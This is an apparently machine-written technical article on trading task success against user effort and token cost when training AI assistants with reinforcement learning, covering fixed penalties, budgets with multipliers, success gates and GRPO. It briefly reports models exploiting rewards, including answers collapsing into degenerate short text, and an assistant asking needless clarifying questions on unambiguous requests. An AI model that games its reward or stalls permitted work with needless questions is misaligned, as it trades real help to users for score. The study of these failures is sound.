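# Fixed penalties, constraints and success gates: trading effort against task success when training AI assistants

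## Success, user effort and token cost as training signals

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it try a task, scoring the result and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to train assistants that work with a person over several turns of conversation. Such an assistant should accomplish the person's task without wasting the person's time or its own computation, so the developer has to combine both aims in one training signal. One way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each unit of effort. Another is to set a limit on effort and let training adjust the penalty to keep the assistant within it. A third is to apply the penalty only to attempts that succeed.

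A request for a small piece of code shows how the aims conflict. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a Python function that tokenizes a text file, or splits it into words and punctuation marks. The user gives the function's name, its one argument and the library to use, but doesn't say which tokenizer to use, whether to convert the text to lowercase, or whether to remove punctuation or very common words. An ordinary language model guessed, converting the text to lowercase and removing both the punctuation and the common words. The user later objected, and the final function was still wrong. A model that Wu and colleagues had trained to collaborate first asked about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation, and its function passed every test.

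An assistant in this position can guess, ask one question or ask many. A guess takes no effort from the user at first, but if it is wrong, the user has to notice the mistake and explain it. One good question needs only a short reply and may be enough. A long questionnaire may raise the odds of success a little further, but answering it takes so much typing that the user could nearly have written the function alone.

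### The policy, the reward and the simulated user

In reinforcement learning, the assistant is called a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. Training changes the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, which is the average over many tasks and many attempts at each.

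In a conversation, the reward has to cover the whole exchange. Wu and colleagues scored the two opening replies from the tokenizing example in several ways. Both replies got zero for solving the task on their own, since the guessed function was wrong and the clarifying question contained no function. A judge of helpfulness preferred the guess, which looked more complete. The question scored much higher than the guess only when the score included the next few turns, where the user's answer led to working code.

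Practice conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so a second language model usually plays the user. This *user simulator* is given the user's goal and reveals it as the conversation goes on. Wu and colleagues instructed theirs to be vague early on, to put in little effort and to make occasional mistakes. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrote precise task descriptions into vague ones. The assistant saw the vague version, and the simulator used the precise one to answer the assistant's questions.

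Replacing real users with simulated ones can change an assistant's success rate considerably. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate of one fixed assistant on a benchmark of tasks that combine conversation with tool use. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. With two small pretrained models as the user, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. Simulators trained to play users came closer, within 10.3 points of the human figure. A developer who uses an over-helpful simulator to set the penalty for asking a question may therefore be setting it for an easier task than the real one.

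### Why effort has to enter the reward

The success reward, *s*, is the part of the reward that records whether, or how well, the assistant accomplished the task. In the simplest case, *s* is 1 if the function passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The effort cost, *c*, is a measured quantity that the developer wants to keep low, such as the number of tokens, turns or questions.

A reward that consists only of *s* does not favour solutions that take less effort. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of models that reason at length before they answer, notes that a correct answer receives the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000.

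The best direct evidence for conversations comes from Sun and colleagues, who trained a 36-billion-parameter model to find the functions in a code repository that a bug report concerns. During training, a simulator graded each of the model's questions by user effort. A question was low-effort if the user could answer it from the original request, medium-effort if the user thought about it and had to say "I don't know", and high-effort if answering required outside work such as reading the code. A wrong answer to a vague request also counted as high effort if the model hadn't asked a question first, because the user then has to find and fix the error.

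Training on success alone raised the task score from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, while the share of low-effort sessions fell slightly, from 43.7% to 42.5%. Adding terms for effort and for the user's stated preferences left the task score almost unchanged at 56.3 and raised the share of low-effort sessions to 75.6%. Removing only the effort term lowered that share to 37.8%, and the model asked burdensome questions increasingly often as training went on.

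The results were less stark on their other task, web research, where success-only training slightly raised the share of low-effort sessions, from 37.6% to 39.6%, compared with 47.7% under the full reward. Training on success alone therefore does not reliably make an assistant more tiresome, but in both tasks it missed most of the available improvement. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a corresponding shift in reward design for simulated conversations, from a single task-success signal to separate reward models for other aspects of how users behave.

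### From scores to a training signal: GRPO

A score does not by itself tell the model what to change. Many of the relevant experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the assistant, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares attempts at the same task with one another:

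1. Take one task and let the current policy attempt it several times. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts for each question; Sun and colleagues used 8 conversations.
2. Give each attempt *i* a single score, rᵢ.
3. Subtract the mean score of the group.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

In a formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

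The result, Aᵢ, is the *group-normalized advantage*. Training then makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how far one update can move the model. In a conversation, the update covers only the assistant's tokens, not the simulated user's replies.

Suppose eight attempts at the tokenizing function score 1 for success and 0 for failure. If four succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this as a bias in the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts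 succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Implementations use a small constant to avoid division by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate also depends on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Any effort penalty is part of rᵢ before the division, so the division rescales it too.

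GRPO needs a single reward for the whole conversation, even when the environment gives partial credit at each turn. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tried two ways to compute it. One adds up the turn rewards. The other first multiplies the reward of turn *j* by γ to the power *j* − 1, with γ between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, the same progress is worth more if it comes earlier, which already puts some pressure on the model to use fewer turns, without an explicit effort penalty.

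GRPO is widely used, though not universal. Wu and colleagues trained with PPO and with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved that with enough data GRPO becomes equivalent to an idealized algorithm with access to the true quality of its current policy at every step. The theorem concerns how well GRPO optimizes a given reward, and the designer still has to decide what goes into rᵢ.

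### Three objectives in one notation

The formulas for the three ways of combining success and effort look similar. In them, E[ ] stands for the expected value, *w* for a penalty coefficient the designer fixes before training, and *B* for a budget.

| Approach | Objective | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximize E[s − w c] | the coefficient w, a price in units of success for each unit of effort |
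| Constrained objective | maximize E[s] subject to E[c] ≤ B | the budget B, in the units of the effort itself |
| Success gate | maximize E[s(1 − w c)] | the coefficient w, and a scale for c that keeps w c below 1 |

In the weighted sum, *w* is an exchange rate. If *c* counts questions and *w* is 0.05, one more question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

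Constrained objectives have no such rate. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a constrained objective to shorten answers to mathematics problems. The model learns to maximize task reward while its answers average at most *B* tokens. Because the limit applies to the average over all problems, answers to hard problems may exceed it if answers to easy ones stay under it. During training, a *multiplier*, λ, replaces *w*. It rises when the model exceeds the budget and falls when the model is under it. The objective can also be reversed to minimize E[c] while keeping E[s] above a *success floor*, which the designer sets.

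The success gate in the table follows Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), which also worked on mathematics. When *s* is either 1 or 0, a success earns 1 − w c and a failure earns 0, regardless of length. Arora and Zanette compare each answer's length with the average length of correct answers to the same problem, then map the result to a value of *c* between 0 and 1. If *w* is below 1, a long correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

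The weighted sum equals E[s] − w E[c], and the gated objective equals E[s] − w E[s c]. With the same *w* and *c*, the gated objective exceeds the weighted sum by w E[(1 − s) c]. For a yes-or-no success reward, this difference is the weighted sum's expected penalty for effort in failed attempts.

As an invented example, suppose that guessing at the tokenizing request succeeds half the time, one well-aimed question raises success to 80%, six well-aimed questions raise it to 85%, and six badly aimed ones raise it only to 75%. Let *c* be the number of questions, which is the same whether or not the assistant succeeds. With *w* at 0.05, the weighted sum gives guessing 0.50, the single question 0.75 and the six good questions 0.55; the gated objective gives 0.50, 0.76 and about 0.60. Asking one question is also the best of these options under a budget of one question in every conversation. Guessing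 scores best under the weighted sum and the gated objective if *w* is 0.4, and is the best option under a budget of zero. The designer's choice of *w* or the budget can therefore matter as much as the form of the objective.

The six badly aimed questions score worse than the single question under any of these settings, because the single question succeeds more often and takes less effort. Among guessing, the single question and the six good questions, none beats another on both success and effort. These three policies lie on the *trade-off curve*, also called the Pareto front. A policy is on this curve if no other policy does at least as well on both measures and better on one.

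*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes two views of this curve. On the axiomatic view, the whole curve is the solution, and someone picks a point from it afterwards. On the utility-based view, the rule for combining the aims is part of the problem statement, and computing the full curve is often unnecessary. A single training run with a fixed *w* fits the utility-based view. Researchers can get closer to the full curve by repeating the run with different values of *w*, as Arora and Zanette did to produce a family of models with different balances of accuracy and length. Such a family shows the combinations that training reached, which may fall short of the best attainable ones.

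### User effort and model tokens

The symbol *c* can stand for the user's effort in reading, typing, looking things up and correcting mistakes, or for the tokens the model generates, which use the provider's computation and make the user wait. Often one is high while the other is low. An assistant may reason through thousands of tokens that the user never reads and then ask one short question. Another may write a single line that makes the user search a codebase for half an hour. A penalty that counts questions also adds nothing for a wrong guess, which Sun and colleagues classed as high effort.

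Wu and colleagues set out to reduce user effort, and their reward penalizes the tokens that users read and write. However, the token counts in their simulated results include only what the model generated. They also timed real sessions in a study with 201 people, and session time is closer to what a user would mean by effort.

Simulated estimates of user effort can be inaccurate. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the trained model asked almost no high-effort questions. When 33 people with programming experience tried the assistants on real coding tasks, it asked more high-effort questions than the models it was compared with, and more easy ones too, though participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions. The researchers partly attribute this to a gap between the simulator's estimates and the effort people perceive.

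Most of the controlled experiments on penalties, budgets and gates avoid these difficulties by counting only model tokens. Liu et al. and Arora and Zanette both trained models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, length is easy to measure and no user takes part. Such results are evidence about how an objective affects the length of a model's output. Only an experiment with conversations can show whether the same objective would teach an assistant to ask one question about the tokenizer instead of six.

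## The case for a fixed penalty coefficient

Developers have trained conversational systems with a fixed penalty on effort for at least a decade, so the evidence for this approach is practical as well as mathematical. Its defenders can also argue that it is more than convenient, because for some users the weighted sum is exactly what the assistant should maximize.

### A constant exchange rate

Suppose a finished task is worth ten minutes of a user's time, and each question from the assistant takes her half a minute to answer. A conversation with success *s* and *c* questions is then worth 10*s* − 0.5*c* minutes to her. Dividing by ten gives *s* − 0.05*c*, the weighted sum with *w* = 0.05, and doesn't change how conversations rank. An assistant that maximizes this sum maximizes exactly what the conversation is worth to her.

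The argument holds only if every question burdens the user equally. It fails if the fifth question irritates her more than the first, or if she would abandon the conversation after the sixth. The burden must also be the same whether or not the task succeeds. That is plausible for time, since ten questions take as long to answer when they lead nowhere as when they lead to working code. A constant rate fits the provider's computing costs even better, because each generated token costs roughly the same.

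A fixed penalty also directs effort to where it helps most. On one request, a first question might raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points and a second by only 4. On another, successive questions might add 20, 10 and 6 points. With a penalty equivalent to 5 points per question, the assistant asks one question about the first request and three about the second, raising the chances of success by a total of 66 points. A limit of two questions per conversation allows the same four questions but gains only 64 points. A limit of two on average would permit the better allocation, but the developer would have to know in advance that two was the right average. With a fixed penalty, the developer needs to know only how much a question burdens the user, and training on vaguer requests would lead to more questions without any change to *w*.

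Some support for fixed penalties comes from their critics. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements, such as fitting a model in a device's memory. But they accept that a penalty may be more appropriate for a soft preference, one of several objectives, or a proxy with no clear threshold. A hard limit in these cases can draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. This often applies to the number of questions an assistant asks a user, since few people would call four acceptable and five unacceptable.

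Ramirez and colleagues also object that on some problems no fixed coefficient leads to the best solution within a given limit. A defender can reply that this is a defect only if there is a limit to meet. Someone whose exchange rate is constant would not prefer the solutions that the weighted sum misses.

The practical argument for a fixed penalty is that it leaves the standard training pipeline intact. Ramirez and colleagues say fixed penalties are popular in deep learning because they produce a single objective without extra variables, require little beyond differentiability, and add little computation to each training step. In reinforcement learning, even the effort measure need not be differentiable. The developer also has no multiplier to update or stabilize. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a method with an adjustable multiplier can keep much of the same pipeline, so convenience should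 not decide the choice when a requirement is firm. They acknowledge that moderate tuning of a fixed coefficient often gives acceptable results. Their experiments cover classification and neural network pruning, not conversations.

### From telephone services to language models

The idea of assigning a numerical value to a conversation is older than language-model assistants. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011) describes ELVIS, a system that let people access their email by telephone. Its designers assigned a utility to each action the system could take and had it choose the one with the highest expected utility. They found that simple reward functions on their own missed essential aspects of performance. For example, the effort a user needed depended on the system, the domain and the task.

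A later telephone service gave information on about 150 restaurants and similar venues in Cambridge. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) reports its reward as 20 for a successful conversation, minus the number of turns. A success in five turns earned 15, a failure in five turns earned −5, and a success that took more than 20 turns scored below zero. Dividing the formula by 20 gives *s* − 0.05*c*, where *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and *c* is the number of turns.

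Other researchers adopted the same pattern. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, built an agent to search a film database and said it should find the correct entry in as few turns as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) describes a turn penalty combined with a success reward as the usual design, and states that this design assumes shorter dialogues are better.

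Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, also called this common practice. They trained a dialogue system and a simulated user together on tasks that could span several domains, such as finding a hotel and a restaurant. Supervised learning from recorded conversations gave a success rate of 58.0%. Reinforcement learning with a success reward and a small penalty per turn raised it to 71.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the turn penalty, but it shows that a system can improve substantially when trained with one. They tuned the reward values between −5 and 5 on development data, so the penalty was chosen because it trained well and may not match the weight any user would give to an extra turn.

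### COLLABLLM: a price on tokens, with a cap

For language-model assistants, Wu and colleagues kept the additive form, charged for tokens instead of turns, and added a term for the quality of the interaction. Their reward for a conversation is:

R = s − min(w × tokens, 1) + q

The task score *s* is the fraction of tests passed for code, the correctness of the answer for mathematics, and the similarity to a reference article for documents. The token count covers what the user reads and writes. A language model judge rates qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1 to give *q*. The three parts have equal weight, so a rating of 1 for engagement counts as much as complete success at the task.

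The coefficient *w* is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics. Reading and writing 1,000 more tokens therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty in a writing conversation and 0.5 in a coding conversation, as long as the total stays below the cap. Wu and colleagues chose a smaller coefficient for documents because document lengths vary a great deal, and a large coefficient would easily push the penalty to its maximum. This reason concerns the scale of the measurements, so it does not establish that programmers mind reading five times as much as writers do.

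The cap is sensible because it keeps the penalty in balance with the other terms. Without it, at a *w* of 0.0005, a correct answer after 3,400 tokens of mathematics would lose 1.7 points for length, more than it gains for being correct. However, the cap also means that the penalty per token is no longer constant. At the same *w*, the penalty reaches 1 at 2,000 tokens, and later tokens add nothing to it. At 0.0001, it reaches 1 only at 10,000 tokens.

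The table gives each measurement for Llama-3.1-8B before and after Wu and colleagues trained it by online DPO.

| Task | w | Penalty stops growing at | Task score (out of 100) | Model tokens per conversation | Judged interactivity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.0001 | 10,000 tokens | 32.2 → 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,000 | 46 → 92 |
| Code | 0.0005 | 2,000 tokens | 9.3 → 13.0 | 1,590 → 1,310 | 22 → 52 |
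| Mathematics | 0.0005 | 2,000 tokens | 11.0 → 16.5 | 3,400 → 2,370 | 44 → 60 |

On mathematics, the average conversation exceeded 2,000 tokens with every version of the model, trained or not, even without counting the user's messages. If the penalty were applied to complete conversations, one of average length would receive the maximum both before and after training, so the saving of about 1,000 tokens would not reduce the penalty.

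However, the reward during training did not always cover a complete conversation, because Wu and colleagues scored each reply on the conversation up to that point plus at most two simulated turns. Suppose a conversation has five equal turns, close to the average in their mathematics training data, and 2,370 tokens in all. The score for the first reply then covers three turns, or about 1,420 tokens, which is below the 2,000-token cap. The score for the third reply covers all five turns and is above the cap. If the conversation has 3,400 tokens, even the first reply's score is slightly above it. The penalty may therefore have discouraged extra tokens mainly in early replies and shorter conversations.

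The trained model still used far fewer tokens on mathematics, so the cap did not prevent shorter conversations. Part of the reduction may have come from the other terms, since a model that understands the problem sooner has less to correct. Prompting the untrained model to ask questions and be concise also reduced its tokens on mathematics, from 3,400 to 2,900.

For documents, most of the gain under the same formula appears to come from judged interactivity. Between the original and the trained model, interactivity adds about 0.46, while the task score and the shorter conversations add about 0.05 each. These figures are approximate because the evaluation left out the user's tokens and its judge may differ from the one used in training. A designer who gives the three terms equal weight is deciding how much interactivity counts, as well as how much tokens count.

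In Wu and colleagues' study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original and 15.6% less than those who used the prompted version, which often asked unnecessary questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the time savings could not have come from stopping after two or three. Some still complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. The study covered only writing, where the token penalty was far from its cap, so it provides no evidence from human users about the coefficient for coding and mathematics.

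None of these results shows that 0.0001 or 0.0005 was a good choice. In their reward-design experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the number of simulated future turns and compared different kinds of reward, but did not vary *w*. They also introduced the token penalty together with the interactivity rating and did not remove the penalty alone, so the evidence supports only the reward as a whole.

A token penalty can also do little to discourage questions. At 0.0005 per token, a question and answer totalling 50 tokens incur a penalty of only 0.025, and a judge that scores engagement may give credit for asking. Wu and colleagues tested their code-trained model, without further training, on a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But it also asked more often when nothing was ambiguous, and answered only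 72% of the unambiguous questions directly, down from 90%.

### Pricing questions by the work they demand

Sun and colleagues penalize each question according to the effort it requires from the user. Their reward is the sum of the task score, an effort term and a preference term. The effort term adds a bonus of 0.05 if all the assistant's questions in a session are low-effort. Each medium-effort question subtracts 0.1, and each high-effort question subtracts 0.5, which is half the value of complete success. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, so the assistant has no reason to avoid asking for something the user can easily supply.

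The preference term similarly gives the assistant another 0.05 for complying fully with the simulated user's stated preference and subtracts points for violations. The assistant loses 1 point for asking any questions of a user who dislikes them, 1 point for each missing question if the user wants at least three, and 0.1 for each long question if the user wants short ones. These numbers stay fixed throughout training, although which rule applies depends on the user.

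Here too the exchange rate is constant only within limits, because Sun and colleagues clip an attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 when they compute the advantage. If the task score is 0.4, one high-effort question already takes the total below zero, so a second one adds no further loss. Similarly, if the task score is 1, the bonuses add nothing.

Sun and colleagues chose the coefficients empirically, to encourage useful questions without letting the model exploit the reward. They report preliminary experiments that switched the penalties and the bonus on and off:

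| Setting | Questions | Good questions | Share of good questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.39% |
| Penalty only | 0.806 | 0.722 | 89.57% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.72% |

The penalty cut the average number of bad questions from 2.26 to 0.08. It also removed about 70% of the good ones, including some that might have helped. Adding the bonus brought back 0.3 good questions on average with no increase in bad ones. This is direct evidence from simulated conversations that fixed penalties and bonuses can change the quality of questions as well as their number. However, the experiments compare the chosen values only with zero, so we don't know whether a penalty of 0.05 or 0.2 would have worked as well as 0.1.

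The penalty shortened conversations without lowering task success. When Sun and colleagues removed the effort term and kept the other two, the task score fell from 56.3 to 53.4 on locating functions and from 26.6 to 23.0 on web research. They suggest that without the term, the model asked many low-quality questions instead of addressing what was blocking it. Where effort is wasted, even a roughly set penalty can reduce effort and improve task success.

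The trained model also asked more questions on some tasks than on others, as we would expect with a fixed penalty. The share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on vague requests to locate functions and stayed low on precise ones. The model asked 1.2 questions on average when it only had to locate the functions, and 1.8 when Sun and colleagues gave it the larger job of fixing the bug, for which they had not trained it.

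In the study with 33 people, participants rated the trained model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained model resolved 71% of the problems, about the same as before training, while GPT-5 resolved 85%. The trained model's ratings were higher even though its success rate had barely changed, as one would expect if people value the conversation separately from the result. Participants also criticized the trained model for asking excessive or generic questions, so the penalties had not eliminated this problem for real users.

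### A very small price on turns and length

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to draft a reply, predict how the user would respond and revise the draft before showing it. They tested it with a simulated user on mathematics, coding and writing, but have not yet tested it with people. Their reward is the task score minus 0.01 times an effort measure between 0 and 1. Half of that measure depends on the number of turns, 40% on the length of the assistant's visible messages and 10% on the length of the user's messages. Hidden drafts don't count towards it, so the penalty covers the user's effort but leaves out much of the provider's.

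A coding conversation may last up to six turns, so each extra turn adds 0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.0008, to the penalty, excluding any penalty for its length. The restaurant telephone service's penalty was 0.05 per turn, about sixty times as much. The length terms are also capped. For writing, the term for the assistant's messages stops growing at 900 tokens, and the trained assistant's conversations averaged 960.

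Zeng and colleagues trained the assistant with and without the effort penalty. The table shows the number of user replies after the opening request, excluding conversations with no replies.

| Task | Task score without penalty | Task score with penalty | User replies without penalty | User replies with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.2 | 79.6 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Coding | 54.4 | 51.1 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
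| Writing | 19.2 | 19.1 | 5.00 | 3.89 |

On writing, the penalty saved the user more than one reply with almost no drop in task score. On coding, it saved fewer replies and the score fell by 3.4 points. On mathematics, it saved no replies and the score fell by 2.5 points, although the assistant's visible messages became 38% shorter.

These losses are larger than the coefficient should allow. The total penalty cannot exceed 0.01, so an assistant that maximized the reward exactly would never give up more than one point out of 100 to save effort. Chance may explain the gap, since the standard errors are about 1.6 points for each mathematics score and 3.1 for each coding score.

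The training method offers another possible explanation. Zeng and colleagues used GRPO with groups of four conversations. If all four succeed at a mathematics problem, their rewards differ only through the penalty. The advantage of attempt *i* is then:

Aᵢ = (w × mean cost − w × cᵢ) / (w × standard deviation of cost) = (mean cost − cᵢ) / (standard deviation of cost)

When all four attempts in a group succeed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient, apart from the effect of a negligible constant in the denominator. A *w* of 0.01 then gives the same signal as a *w* of 1. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, this happens in about 41% of groups. The coefficient also cancels when all four attempts fail. Leaving out the division would make the signal proportional to *w* again. A defender of fixed penalties can therefore attribute the problem to the normalization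 and keep the objective, but a developer who uses GRPO cannot assume that the model will trade success for effort at the rate set by *w*.

The system around the model also affects conversation length. Zeng and colleagues trained the same model with the same reward but a simpler prompt and no drafting loop. Its writing conversations ended after one turn, and it scored 17.9. With the drafting loop, but still without training the model to predict the user's replies, conversations averaged 5.7 turns and the score was almost the same (18.0).

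## The case for constraints: budgets on effort and floors on success

Knowing the penalty coefficient does little to help a developer predict the conversations that training will produce. Zeng and colleagues used the same coefficient for every task, yet their simulated users replied far more often on writing than on mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the reward. A developer who wants users to send at most two replies on average can instead set that limit as a constraint and have the training algorithm search for a coefficient that meets it.

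### A limit that others can check

A finished assistant either meets a limit on effort or doesn't, and Ramirez and colleagues base an argument about accountability on this. Suppose a company limits its support assistant to an average of two questions per conversation. Anyone with access to the logs can count the questions and object if the average is 2.6. If the company later decides to allow three, it has to change the number in its specification, where others can see it.

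With a fixed penalty, an engineer can cause the same increase by lowering *w* from 0.05 to 0.03. The change looks like hyperparameter tuning, the routine search for settings that make training work well, and may look that way even to the engineer. Outsiders can still measure how many questions the assistant asks, but they have no stated level to compare that number with. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a developer whose classifier must keep a fairness gap at zero. The developer accepts a small gap in exchange for higher accuracy, then reports only the accuracy.

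A limit is also set in units of effort, such as the number of questions asked. A manager who knows nothing about reinforcement learning can judge whether two questions are too many, but would struggle to choose between coefficients of 0.05 and 0.03. The limit also keeps its meaning when other parts of the reward change. If a developer starts scoring success from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes a hundred times weaker relative to success, while a budget of two questions stays the same.

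But the accountability comes from publishing the limit, and a developer could do that and still train with a fixed penalty, trying new coefficients until the assistant complies. Ramirez and colleagues reply that each attempt takes a full training run, whereas a method that adjusts the coefficient during training can reach the limit in one run. The argument also applies only to firm requirements, such as a provider's computing capacity or a promise in a customer contract.

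### How a multiplier enforces a limit

The formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) defines the constrained version by adding one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. The best policy has the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit. In a conversation, the cost could be 1 whenever the assistant asks a question and 0 otherwise.

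To maximize E[s] subject to E[c] ≤ B, we can combine the two in a single expression called the *Lagrangian*:

L(policy, λ) = E[s] − λ (E[c]/B − 1)

The bracketed term measures the violation relative to the budget. It is 0.5 if effort is 50% over budget and −0.2 if effort is 20% under. The aim is to find the policy with the highest L when λ takes the non-negative value that makes L lowest. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the best. If a policy is under budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals E[s]. The best policy is therefore the most successful one within the budget, which solves the original problem.

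Nobody can check every λ for every policy, so primal-dual training alternates between two updates:

1. **Policy.** Hold λ fixed and improve the policy's L. The part of L that doesn't involve the policy makes no difference here, so this step trains the model on the reward s − (λ/B)c. That is a weighted sum with *w* equal to λ/B.
2. **Multiplier.** Hold the policy fixed and move λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(E[c]/B − 1), so a downhill step of size η gives λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c]/B − 1)).

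A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero, so λ keeps its starting value. Updating λ takes little extra time. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, on classification and network pruning, it added 5.2% and 1.6% to training time.

As an invented example, take a budget of two questions per conversation, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero.

| Batch | Average questions | Relative violation | λ after the update | Penalty per question (λ/B) |
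|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 3.0 | +0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.065 |

In the first batch, the assistant asks twice as many questions as the budget allows, so λ rises from 0 to 0.10. At that value, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. The second batch is still over budget, so this threshold rises to 7.5 points. The assistant then asks fewer questions than the budget allows, and the threshold falls to 6.5. If training settles, the penalty keeps the average at two questions, or is zero if the assistant would ask fewer than two anyway.

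The developer sets the average number of questions, and training finds this penalty. In the earlier example, the best allocation was one question about the first request and three about the second. A budget averaging two questions per request would lead training to a penalty between 4 and 6 points, which produces that allocation. Knowing the right average may be easier or harder than knowing how much a question burdens the user.

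The multiplier is also a useful diagnostic. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the model cannot meet the limit.

### LACONIC: a budget on average length

LACONIC, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, applies this method to the length of answers to mathematics problems. With a budget of *B* tokens, each training step does the following:

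1. Sample a group of answers to each problem and score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
2. Give an answer of length *L* the cost c = max((L − B)/B, 0).
3. Compute s − λc for each answer and use the results as the rewards in a GRPO update.
4. Find the average length of the answers in the batch, L̄, and change λ by η(L̄/B − 1), keeping it between zero and a ceiling.

The cost in step 2 is clipped at zero, whereas the Lagrangian uses the plain ratio (L − B)/B. That ratio keeps falling as an answer gets shorter, even below the budget, so a model could always increase its reward by cutting a 1,000-token answer to 200. When Liu and colleagues trained with the plain ratio, the answers quickly collapsed into extremely short, degenerate text and the success reward dropped sharply. Clipping sets the cost of every answer within the budget to zero, so the model gains nothing by shortening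 it further. The multiplier update still uses the plain average, so short answers can offset long ones there.

The ceiling on λ prevents a different failure, in which a long correct answer earns less than a short wrong one. Suppose that *B* is 2,000 tokens and the longest answer the system allows, Lmax, is 4,000. A correct answer of that length has a cost of 1. If λ were 1.5, it would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a wrong 500-token answer would earn zero, so training would favour the wrong answer. A correct answer of length *L* earns more than zero as long as λ is below B/(L − B). This threshold is lowest for the longest answers, so Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at B/(Lmax − B), which is 1 in this example, and any λ below it ensures that every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

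However, the ceiling also limits how firmly training can enforce the budget. If λ reaches the ceiling while the average is still above *B*, the penalty cannot grow further. In LACONIC, ranking correct answers above wrong ones therefore takes priority over meeting the budget.

Clipping has a cost of its own. The best way to stay within an average budget may be to keep easy answers very short and spend the savings on hard problems. Under the clipped cost, the model has no reason to make those savings, and it still pays for long answers to hard problems. Liu and colleagues bound the success that this can lose. Write R for a policy's success rate and C for its average clipped cost. Let π\* be the best policy within the budget, and let π♯ and λ♯ be the policy and multiplier that an idealized version of the algorithm settles on. Then:

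R(π\*) − R(π♯) ≤ λ♯ C(π\*)

By assumption, π♯ maximizes R − λ♯C, so it scores at least as high as π\* on that objective. Rearranging gives R(π\*) − R(π♯) ≤ λ♯C(π\*) − λ♯C(π♯). The last term can only reduce the right-hand side, so dropping it gives the bound. If the multiplier settles at zero, the bound is zero and clipping does not lower R.

In the worst case, λ♯ is at its ceiling, the best policy mixes answers of maximum length with almost empty ones, and the bound becomes B/Lmax. Liu and colleagues used a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of about 4,000 during training, so the bound allows a success rate up to 50 percentage points below the best available. They call the bound conservative, and in practice their model used 52% fewer tokens than the original while its average accuracy fell by less than one point. The theorem also assumes exact averages and the best policy at every training step.

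As with a fixed penalty, GRPO's normalization cancels the size of λ in groups where every answer is correct, so in those groups λ determines only whether there is pressure to save tokens, not how strong it is. The feedback still works because training can lower λ to exactly zero when answers stay under budget, but λ/B no longer reliably measures how much success training will give up to save a token.

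### Leash: a moving penalty against a constant one

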